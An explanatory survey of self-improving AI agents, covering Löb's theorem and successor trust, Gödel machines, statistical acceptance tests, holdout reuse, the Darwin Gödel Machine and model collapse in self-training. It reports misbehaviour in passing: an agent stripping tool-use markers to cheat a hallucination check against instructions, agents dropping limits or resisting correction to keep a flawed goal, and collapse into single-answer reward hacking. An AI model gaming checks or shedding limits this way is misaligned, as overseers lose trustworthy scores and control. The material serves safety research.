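1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can prove that it proves this, and can carry the reasoning through, so it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T can check any proof of L, so it proves □L → □□L.
4. Putting these together, T proves □L → □φ.
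5. Now suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ.
6. But this is exactly what L asserts, so T proves L.
7. Having proved L, T proves □L, and therefore φ.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. But before approving the successor, the parent has to prove that those actions really will be safe. It still lacks a proof that, for every action the successor might take, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

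By Löb's theorem, T can prove this link for a given action only if it can already prove that action safe. A parent that could prove the link for every action could also prove every action safe, including deleting all its users' files. The parent could try to check each of the successor's actions in advance, but a better successor is worth building because it will think of actions its parent didn't.

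Some limits don't require this kind of trust. The parent can check that its successor's code contains a particular rule and requires later successors to contain it too. This check only involves the text of the program, so it doesn't depend on whether the successor's proofs are true. The limit can then pass unchanged from each agent to the next. But no successor can improve the rule, and the check doesn't establish that following it is safe.

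### The Gödel machine and tiling agents

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only when it has proof that the change is an improvement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the machine's initial program as having two parts. One part interacts with the world. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that the replacement will achieve higher utility than the current one.

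An agent that modifies itself only when it can prove the change would raise its utility cannot be misled by a lucky test result, but it will remove a limit if it proves that doing so would raise its utility. Its proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agent needs prior probabilities for different environments, and that it must assume its memory is reliable even to work out correlations in its own experience.

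In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied sequences of agents in which each one approves the next, and called this tiling. They named the problem of trust between generations the Löbian obstacle. The simplest way round it is to give each parent a stronger proof system than its child. A parent whose system includes the extra axiom "T is reliable" can trust a child that uses T. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, and a stack of ten such axioms lasts only ten generations. An infinite stack doesn't help, because the first child must receive a smaller stack, and any such sequence of shrinking stacks ends after finitely many steps.

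Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work describes two ways to continue the line of agents without this loss. The first uses an endless series of systems, in which each trusts the next but not itself. Without a further restriction, the first system could shift its own proofs one place along the series and so end up trusting itself, which would bring the contradiction back. The step at position n therefore applies only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The agent can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n. The line can continue forever, but every agent in it believes that set theory is inconsistent, which is an undesirable belief for a reasoning machine.

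The second way adds an unknown number k to the system. If k is above zero, the agent may trust a proof after replacing k with k − 1 in its conclusion. If a child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for k − 1. People outside the system know that k can be as large as they like, but the agent never learns that k is above zero, so all its trust in its successors remains conditional. It also isn't clear what k would mean to the agent.

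Letting the agent act on a proof that a proof exists also fails, as Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains. If the successor may act either because a statement is true or because it has a proof, the parent knows only that one of the two holds, and it cannot infer the statement's truth from the existence of a proof. Weaver instead adds a notion of "assertible" to arithmetic. The resulting systems can in effect verify their own soundness, but they give up the assumption that every statement either is or is not assertible.

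*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem beyond mathematical proof. The derivation above requires an agent that can draw conclusions from if-then statements, know what it has proved, and know that it knows this. Many standard models of knowledge and belief in philosophy, game theory and computer science grant all three abilities, and become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency. Any logic that does so must weaken at least one of the abilities or restrict what the agent can say about itself.

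A commenter on Demski's *Seeking collaborators*, which sets out a research programme on tiling, suggested a more practical compromise. Designers could fix the top level of the learning algorithm and let the AI improve everything beneath it. The AI would then never have to approve a new version of the part that approves changes. This gives up full self-improvement, a problem the commenter thought still mattered for systems that rewrite themselves all the way to superintelligence.

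### Keeping a goal is easier than keeping a limit

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future.

Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on which goal it uses to judge the future and whether it realises that changing its goal will change its behaviour. Suppose an agent values solved problems and expects to solve eight a day. It could rewrite its goal so that every day scores ten regardless of how many problems it solves, and it would then solve none. If it judges the future by the goal it will have then, it compares ten with eight and makes the change, but if it uses its current goal, it compares zero with eight and refuses. Even an agent that uses its current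 goal might make the change by accident if it doesn't realise that the rewrite will affect its behaviour, because it expects to solve eight problems a day either way.

This result applies to the agent's goal but not to a limit outside that goal. If an agent wants a high test score and a limit of one sentence per round slows it down, its current goal gives it a reason to remove the limit. One of Armstrong's critics made the same point by comparing a satisficer to someone who only wants money and can suspend the law at will, and so isn't honest in any lasting sense.

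Writing the limit into the goal would solve this, but only if the designers get the goal right. An agent that reliably preserves a flawed proxy will keep over-optimising it. It also has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected version would do worse by its current standards.

### Systems that test instead of proving

Much of this theory concerns agents that maximise expected utility or demand proofs, and current systems do neither in a strict sense. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* shows how far practice has moved from the original idea. The system keeps a growing archive of coding agents, creates new ones by having agents modify their own code, and scores them on tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems by what they update and what signals drive the change. A system that relies on signals such as test scores avoids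 the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't try to prove anything about its successors, but it has only statistical evidence that a change was an improvement.

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument that sufficiently capable systems will come to resemble expected-utility maximisers anyway. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. Sophisticated agents would probably avoid such losses, so they would probably act like maximisers.

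The argument that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid exploitation doesn't show that it would drop its limits. Most agents will never meet a trader who offers the exact series of swaps that would exploit them, so the pressure to become a maximiser may be weak. More importantly, the argument doesn't determine what the agent maximises. An agent that puts a high value on keeping a limit is just as safe from exploitation as one that puts no value on it.

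An agent can also lose a limit without reasoning about it. Suppose the coding agent's limit is written on the page that it revises. If dropping the limit raises the test score, the acceptance rule will keep the first redraft that leaves it out. A limit that doesn't affect the score is also at risk, because a redraft may omit it by chance while improving something else. If 2% of accepted redrafts omit the limit and none restores it, the chance that it survives 100 accepted changes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Designers can prevent this by storing the limit where the agent cannot edit it, as Pu and colleagues do with the acceptance criteria in their example. This protects the limit's text, but the agent could still write a separate program to which the limit doesn't apply.

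## How can a system tell a real improvement from a lucky test score?

Most self-improving systems cannot prove that a change is an improvement, as a Gödel machine would, so they test it instead. Every test score is partly luck, so a loop that keeps the highest scorer will sometimes keep a change that does nothing or does harm. An acceptance test guards against this by keeping a change only if it beats the current version by a set margin, on evidence that the system did not choose. The margin is a damping mechanism because smaller differences in score, which are often noise, have no effect on the next round. It works like a deadband in control engineering, which is a range of errors that a controller ignores.

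### How luck turns into drift

Suppose an agent tests 100 variants of itself on 400 questions. None is better than the current version, and each has the same 50% chance of getting any question right. A variant's score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 56%. The plain acceptance rule would probably keep it and record a gain of about 6 points.

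Keeping a useless change may do little harm, but a lucky score can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose every variant is really 1 point worse than the version it came from, and the agent tests 100 new variants on 400 new questions each round. The highest-scoring variant still outscores the current version about 97% of the time, and its average lead is 5 points. After ten rounds, the recorded gains add up to more than 50 points, while true accuracy has fallen from 50% to about 40%. Using new questions each round doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses the same questions to pick the winner and to measure its gain.

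### Fresh questions and a margin

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and confirm it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so a winner that is no real improvement has an expected score of 50% on the second. If the second set also has 400 questions, requiring a score at least 4.1 points above 50% accepts such a winner 5% of the time and a winner that is truly 5 points better 64% of the time.

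Without a second set, the margin has to allow for 100 chances of a lucky score. Keeping the risk of accepting a useless variant at 5% then requires a margin of 8.2 points, which a variant that is truly 5 points better would reach only 10% of the time. The selector in the clinical experiment had no second set, since it chose among prompts by their scores on the notes Pythia had learned from.

These figures are based on a known accuracy for the current version, but its measured score is noisy too. A careful tester therefore gives both versions the same questions and looks at those that only one version gets right. Pu and colleagues describe a benchmark, Trace Evolution Bench, that also includes retests of unchanged agents with matching random seeds, which show how much scores vary when nothing has improved.

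### Dividing an error allowance over many rounds

A 5% risk of error in each test adds up to a large risk over a long series. If an agent tested one useless candidate in each of 40 rounds, it would accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. To keep the total risk below δ, the loop can limit the error probability to δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third and so on. These limits add up to δ. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if each round depends on the ones before it.

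Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this principle to self-modification. Their theorem requires that, whatever has happened so far, test k has at most an αₖ chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. If the αₖ add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a real improvement on the tested score, provided the scoring rule and the source of questions stay the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, since a loop that rejected every change would satisfy it.

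The system can screen candidates by any method, but it must then freeze one candidate and the test, and deduct the allowance, before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted tests still use up their allowance, because otherwise an agent could restart a test until it passed.

Halving the allowance makes later tests very strict. An allowance of δ/[k(k+1)] for test k shrinks more slowly and still adds up to δ, because each term equals δ/k − δ/(k+1). Wu and colleagues also give a number of paired questions that is enough to detect a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β:

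n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

With a total risk of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 2 points, this gives:

| Test number | Fresh questions if the allowance halves | Fresh questions with δ/[k(k+1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 502,000 | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 million | 158,000 |

The formula is cautious, and tests that account for how often the two versions disagree can need far fewer questions. The system can also stop a test early if it treats the test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows by 20% whenever only the candidate answers a question correctly and shrinks by 20% whenever only the current version does. The system can check the stake after every question and accept the candidate once the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever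 reaching 1/α is at most α. For an allowance of 5%, the stake must reach 20, and 17 straight wins would be enough.

### What the statistical tests achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a small problem with known answers, in which a program chooses how finely to divide an interval when computing 36 integrals. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds for each acceptance rule:

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Integrals solved at the end | Evaluations per run |
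|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a shared 5% allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Almost all the benefit came from confirming each candidate on new evidence. Dividing the allowance among the rounds added overhead without preventing any more errors. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the quick screen wrongly accepted no candidates.

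In a second simulation, sharing the allowance cut the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Sharing also made the agent reject more real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, the agent accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 when each test had its own 5% risk. A shared allowance therefore makes most sense where a single bad change could do serious damage.

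The paper also reports two rounds of real training on an image classifier. In the first, a lower learning rate produced a candidate that beat its parent by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher than its parent on the development images but slightly lower on the confirmation images, so the system kept the parent. In a final check on separate images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points ahead. This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but not that the shared allowance helps, because an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. The current version of the paper no longer counts several gains from earlier experiments as certified, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

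Shrinking allowances can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the loop will accept only a finite number of changes. In their simulation, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test with at most 512 observations. Under the shared allowance, its chance of passing on the tenth test was under 5%, and no test with the same allowance and number of observations could have raised that chance above 15%.

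### Why reusing a test is harder than it looks

Fresh questions are expensive, especially if people have to write and mark them, so developers often reuse a test. Reuse is fairly safe if they listed all the variants before testing any of them, because the best score due to luck rises slowly as the list grows. If every variant is useless and has a 50% chance of getting each of 400 questions right, the best of 1,000 variants scores about 58%, and the best of 10,000 about 60%.

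Reusing a test is much less safe if later variants depend on earlier results. Suppose an agent fills in 100 answer sheets at random for 400 yes-or-no questions and learns the score of each sheet. It flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. Each sheet is now right slightly more than half the time on those 400 questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. It scores about 65% on the 400 questions and 50% on any others. With 1,000 sheets, the vote scores about 90% on the original questions.

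One defence is to reveal less. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses analyses based on description length, which in this case amount to counting the histories an agent could have seen. If the test reports only "accept" or "reject", there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories after k rounds. Listing the variant that each history would lead to turns the adaptive problem into a fixed list, although a very long one. For N possible variants, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that no score will overstate true accuracy by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

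n ≥ ln(N/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of at most 2 points and 95% confidence, the total number of questions is:

| Rounds | Fixed list, one test | Fresh test every round | One reused test, decisions only | Same, but stopping after five acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 9,500 | 950,000 | 90,000 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,400 | 12.4 million | 870,000 | 41,000 |

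The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds for a fixed list, but in proportion to the number of rounds for a reused test that reveals only its decisions. Limiting acceptances greatly reduces the data needed because the agent learns very little from a long run of rejections.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a reusable holdout that allows a test to return scores as well as decisions. The agent can use a training set freely but can access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each variant, Thresholdout compares the variant's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus a little random noise, it returns the training score. Otherwise, the agent has probably overfitted, so Thresholdout returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts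 one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

The protection comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that swapping any one holdout question would hardly change the answers. For a budget B, noise of size σ and n holdout questions, the swap changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most exp(2B/(σn)). With a budget of 10, noise of 0.02 and 10,000 questions, this limit is about 1.1, so the agent can learn almost nothing about any particular question. With only 400 questions, the limit is about 12, which gives little protection. Under a second version of the guarantee, the budget can grow a hundredfold if the holdout set grows tenfold.

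Thresholdout is better at detecting gross overfitting than at confirming small gains. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives an error bound that is always at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the permitted chance of failure. With a threshold of 2 points and 95% confidence, this minimum is about 9 points.

### Limiting what the agent can become

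A system can also reuse a test safely if the range of predictors it could turn itself into is limited. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available predictors can label in every possible way. (The paper first circulated as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.) For example, the sign of a polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. An agent that keeps raising the degree because its fit improves will eventually be able to match random labels, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that it will do well on new cases.

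Their main theorem states that a guarantee covering every possible source of data exists if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because the union of many small families of predictors can be very large.

The proposed rule, Two-Gate, has two requirements. First, a new version's error on validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most by which measured and true error can differ for any permitted predictor. Even if the old version's measured error is too high by ε and the new one's is too low by ε, the true error still falls by at least τ. Second, the new version must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data. Because ε covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same data for any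 number of edits. The margin also limits how many edits can succeed. If the error starts at 40%, the best permitted predictor has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, at most 30 edits can succeed.

The required margin can be very large. Ignoring constants, ε is about √(K/n) for a VC dimension of K and n validation examples. If K is 100 and n is 10,000, an edit would have to lower the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the margin would fall to about 2 points, but modern neural networks have VC dimensions far above 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts, and they report no experiments. Their proof that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that the agent's utility directly rewards extra capacity.

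*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety training. If an agent's edits can expand its capacity without limit, a finite amount of human correction may no longer generalise to what it becomes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with coding benchmarks. Its archive starts with one simple coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Another model reads the parent's test logs and suggests a new feature, which the parent writes into its own code. The resulting child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

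To save money, the system gives more tests to more promising agents. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, every agent attempts ten tasks, those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the best go on to 200 in total. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. It had learned to replace specific pieces of text instead of rewriting whole files, and to make several attempts and choose among them. The table compares this with weaker versions of the system:

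| Version | SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| Original agent writes every modification | 39.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% |

The archive limits the damage from both bad changes and unlucky scores. A harmful edit doesn't become the starting point for every later agent, and a good agent with an unlucky score can still be used to produce new ones. The lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored below their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that Ren describes, goes further and judges each agent by how well all its descendants perform.

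Luck cannot explain a 30-point gain on 200 tasks, because the best of 80 equally good agents would typically score at most 9 points above average. But selection did inflate scores on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. Performance rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose among agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

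Results on other models were mixed. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search had not used that model. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models on Polyglot by just over 1 point, which could easily be chance.

A sound acceptance test shows that the proxy has improved, but the proxy can still differ from the goal. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have run tools. The software added special markers to records of real tool use, and the evaluator checked whether a model had copied those markers into its own text, which meant it was inventing results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best solution that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2. More questions or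 a wider margin would only have strengthened the evidence that the cheating agent was better, because the cheat really did raise the score.

### Should the evaluator stay fixed?

The guarantees from Wu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues hold only if the agent cannot weaken the acceptance test. Wu and colleagues put the scoring code, the confirmation data and the record of allowances used in a protected layer. Wang and colleagues point out that if the agent is allowed to edit its acceptance test, the test needs a safeguard, and that safeguard needs another to protect it. They do not claim to solve this regress.

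There is also evidence that evaluators can deteriorate when they change along with the system. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which graders became more lenient without any gain in ability. In another, models that set and solved their own problems increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

On the other hand, a fixed test becomes less useful over time. Each use reveals more about its questions, and once a system answers nearly all of them correctly, the test can't detect further improvement. A fixed evaluator also keeps its flaws while the system gets better at finding them. Better tests can make a large difference. Pu and colleagues report that TeSearch, a method that searches for compact sets of tests, rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed a coding agent's behaviour, while the tests already supplied with the agent's code rejected 25.3%. TeSearch wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left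 behaviour the same.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators alongside its agents but divides the process into epochs to keep the scores stable. When the criteria change, the system can also rescore earlier agents under the new criteria. If a new grader gives everyone three extra points, rescoring removes the false gain.

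Rescoring earlier agents with a new evaluator doesn't help if that evaluator happens to favour the current agent's style, because the current agent will then beat its predecessors for the wrong reason. Someone still has to check each new evaluator against a fixed set of trusted cases that the loop cannot edit or train on, but this set can be much smaller than the evaluator itself. If the evaluator changes less often than the agent, the cases will also be used less often, so they will become unreliable more slowly than an ordinary test.

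## What has stopped language models from getting worse as they train or rewrite themselves?

Language models can now write their own training data, grade their own answers and edit their own instructions. In experiments so far, the most dependable safeguard has been to include something the changing model did not produce, such as human text or labels from a frozen earlier copy. This isn't always enough, because training can go wrong even when the score comes from a real test.

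### Replacing data or adding to it

Suppose a company trains a model on human text, trains the next model on text the first one wrote, and keeps repeating this. Each model learns from a finite sample, so it copies some chance patterns in the sample and misses some rare events. If these errors build up over the generations, the output becomes narrower and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

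A model that learns only an average shows why the treatment of old data matters. Each generation estimates the average from N data points, then produces N new points around its estimate. If individual points have variance σ², the error in the first estimate has variance σ²/N. When each later generation trains only on the previous generation's synthetic points, it keeps the earlier error and adds a new one with the same variance. With nothing to correct the estimate, the error variance grows to tσ²/N by generation t.

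Now let each generation train on all the data so far, human and synthetic. At generation t the newest batch is one of t, so its random error moves the average by only 1/t as much. The variance is then

(σ²/N) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. Old errors stay in the data, but new ones count for less and less, just as a shrinking step calmed the model that retrained on its whole history.

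Replacing the data also reduces variety. The variance of N samples around their own mean is, on average, 1 − 1/N times the true variance. With N = 100, a loop that replaces its data each generation keeps 37% of the original variance after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. If the data accumulate instead, generation t loses a fraction 1/(Nt²) of the variance, and about 98% of the original variance survives indefinitely.

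Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules, they again found that replacing the data made the models worse, while accumulating it avoided collapse.

The limit applies only to random errors. Suppose each synthetic batch also has a small bias δ in the same direction, perhaps because a filter favours longer text. The table compares three policies after 100 rounds of synthetic data:

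| Training data | Variance of random error, in units of σ²/N | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 101 | 100δ |
| Everything so far | 1.6 | 4.2δ |
| Latest synthetic batch with 10% fresh human data | 5.3 | 9δ |

Accumulation looks best here, but its bias grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and passes 9δ after about 12,000 rounds. Including a fixed share of fresh human data in every round keeps the bias at 9δ permanently, because the fresh data moves each generation back towards the truth.

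Models can also choose training data without writing it. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings. Training on these pages raised scores on a broad knowledge test by 12% compared with training on unfiltered pages. The text still comes from outside the loop, although the model's ratings determine which pages are kept.

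### When the model votes on the right answer

The results on accumulation concern models that imitate text. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward based on the model's own answers. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. The most common final answer to each problem became its label. Answers that matched the label received a reward of 1, the rest received 0, and training made the rewarded answers more likely.

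At its peak, the model scored about twice as high on separate competition problems as it had before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched the best results of a version trained on correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of that version's final score after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because identical answers always agree, its reward jumped as its accuracy fell.

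The early gains come from the model becoming more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the model's chance of giving the right one. With enough votes, the majority label is right if p is above ½ and wrong if p is below ½. Training then pushes p towards 1 in the first case and towards 0 in the second, so ½ is an unstable fixed point, and smaller steps only make p leave it more slowly. A model with p = 0.6 on two questions and 0.3 on a third has an average accuracy of 50% at first and 67% once all its answers have become certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

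Collecting more votes helps only if the right answer is already in the lead. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by a margin Δ in probability, with K possible answers and G votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) shows that the chance of a wrong label is at most

(K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2).

For two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, this bound falls from 53% with 32 votes to 0.005% with 500. If the wrong answer is the more probable one, more votes make the wrong label more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that systematic errors in the labels need not shrink with more data.

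If the model learned each question separately, accuracy in the example would level off at 67%. It can fall to almost nothing only if the model finds a shortcut that works on every question, such as always giving the same answer, which earns the maximum reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B ended up answering 1 to nearly everything. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about how often 1 was correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and earned full reward both times.

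### Which remedies worked

Shafayat and colleagues' most direct remedy was to freeze the labels. Before training, the model voted once on every problem, and those labels were used throughout. Training became much more stable and reached about the same performance as it had with changing labels. The model could no longer earn reward by changing what counted as correct, which removed the positive feedback. But frozen labels preserve the starting model's mistakes, so they probably limit how far it can improve.

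Correct answers to 1% of the problems were also enough to determine when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO, as judged by how strongly the votes agreed, kept the model improving through three passes over the data. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes this kind of filtering as delaying collapse in the tested setting, which is safer than concluding that it prevents collapse.

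Weak majorities cause extra problems under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning method. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for all the answers in a group responding to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share f of the answers matches the most common one, each of these gets a normalised reward of √((1 − f)/f). This is 0.33 when 90% of the answers agree but 3 when only 10% do, so GRPO reinforces each matching answer most strongly when the label is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes withholding positive rewards unless one answer clearly leads.

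Other remedies bring in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that a tool has checked. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) substantially reduced collapse by supplying true labels for carefully chosen questions that the vote had got wrong, although one model, Phi-4-mini, still tended to collapse when trained without a KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* instead stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, which kept the model from drifting towards a single answer.

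*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also covers a slowly updated teacher model and an alarm for when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. Researchers have not settled when training without labels works at all, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), and some reported gains may come from test questions the model had already seen.

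### Rise and collapse with real tests

Models can get worse even without wrong labels. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding only programs that passed all their tests. In a single 200-step run, the larger model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end.

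Lin calls this over-optimisation, but the reward the model was trained on fell. The model had therefore moved away from the best policy for that reward, which suggests unstable training more than a flawed proxy.

Most of the experiments used chains of ten campaigns, each with up to 20 training steps. The plain version used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded outputs more likely, and started each campaign from the end of the last. Lin compared it with several alternatives:

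- Memory between campaigns. A system called CARE keeps a record of past campaigns, continues from the best version of the last one, and shortens the next if performance fell steeply.
- Early stopping. Each campaign starts from the best version so far and ends three steps after the point at which the previous campaign peaked, with a minimum of eight steps.
- GRPO. This replaces the update rule, so that each program's reward depends on how it compares with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

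The table shows average pass rates at the end of the chain, with the number of runs in brackets. Lin gives conflicting counts for GRPO at the smaller size.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 4.9% (5) | 11.8% (5) |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5% (5) | 13.8% (5) |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% (5) | 22.2% (3) |
| REINFORCE with randomly chosen settings | Not tested | 20.1% (3) |
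| GRPO | 6.8% (4 or 5) | 20.7% (5) |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7% (4 or 5) | 20.4% (5) |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not tested | 17.0% (3) |

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model passed 25% in a separate evaluation. On these figures, every method made the larger model worse on average. Early stopping lowered its score the least, while plain REINFORCE cut it by more than half.

Lin attributes the effect of model size to the kind of information available. The smaller model lost most of its gains by the end of each campaign, so returning to a better version (memory) helped, while its step-by-step scores were too noisy for early stopping to do better. The larger model kept more of its gains without help and gave a clearer signal during training, which suited early stopping. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. For the smaller model, memory beat early stopping by only 1.3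 points, and two of the five runs supplied more than 90% of the gain from memory.

None of the methods removed the fall within a campaign. In plain training of the larger model, the collapse typically began around step 17 of 20, and about 78% of the drop from peak to end came in a single step, so a rule that acts between campaigns comes too late to prevent it. The early-stopping rule also lags by one campaign because it sets each campaign's length from the previous one. GRPO left an average drop of 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE, and its advantage came from carrying more progress into the next campaign. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs by about 3 points each. The third reached 65% in its seventh campaign but fell from 35% to zero in its tenth.

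### How far to trust the collapse figures

Lin also reports that KL penalties failed. In three 50-step campaigns, a penalty of strength 0.05 produced final pass rates of 7%, 10% and 8%, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% for plain training. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each campaign to the damaged model left by the previous one, but that cannot explain the first campaign, which started from an undamaged model. The penalty was also too weak for the result to be much evidence about stronger ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty can make an output up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as under the anchor.

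Some of the apparent collapse is probably noise. Each score during training came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. For a model that passes 25% of the time, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points, and differences in difficulty between problems add more. Even if the model never changed, the highest of 20 scores would usually beat the last one, and noise of about 9 points would produce an average gap of 17 points. Noise would also make much of the fall appear in a single step. Lin averages some scores over five steps, which reduces the noise.

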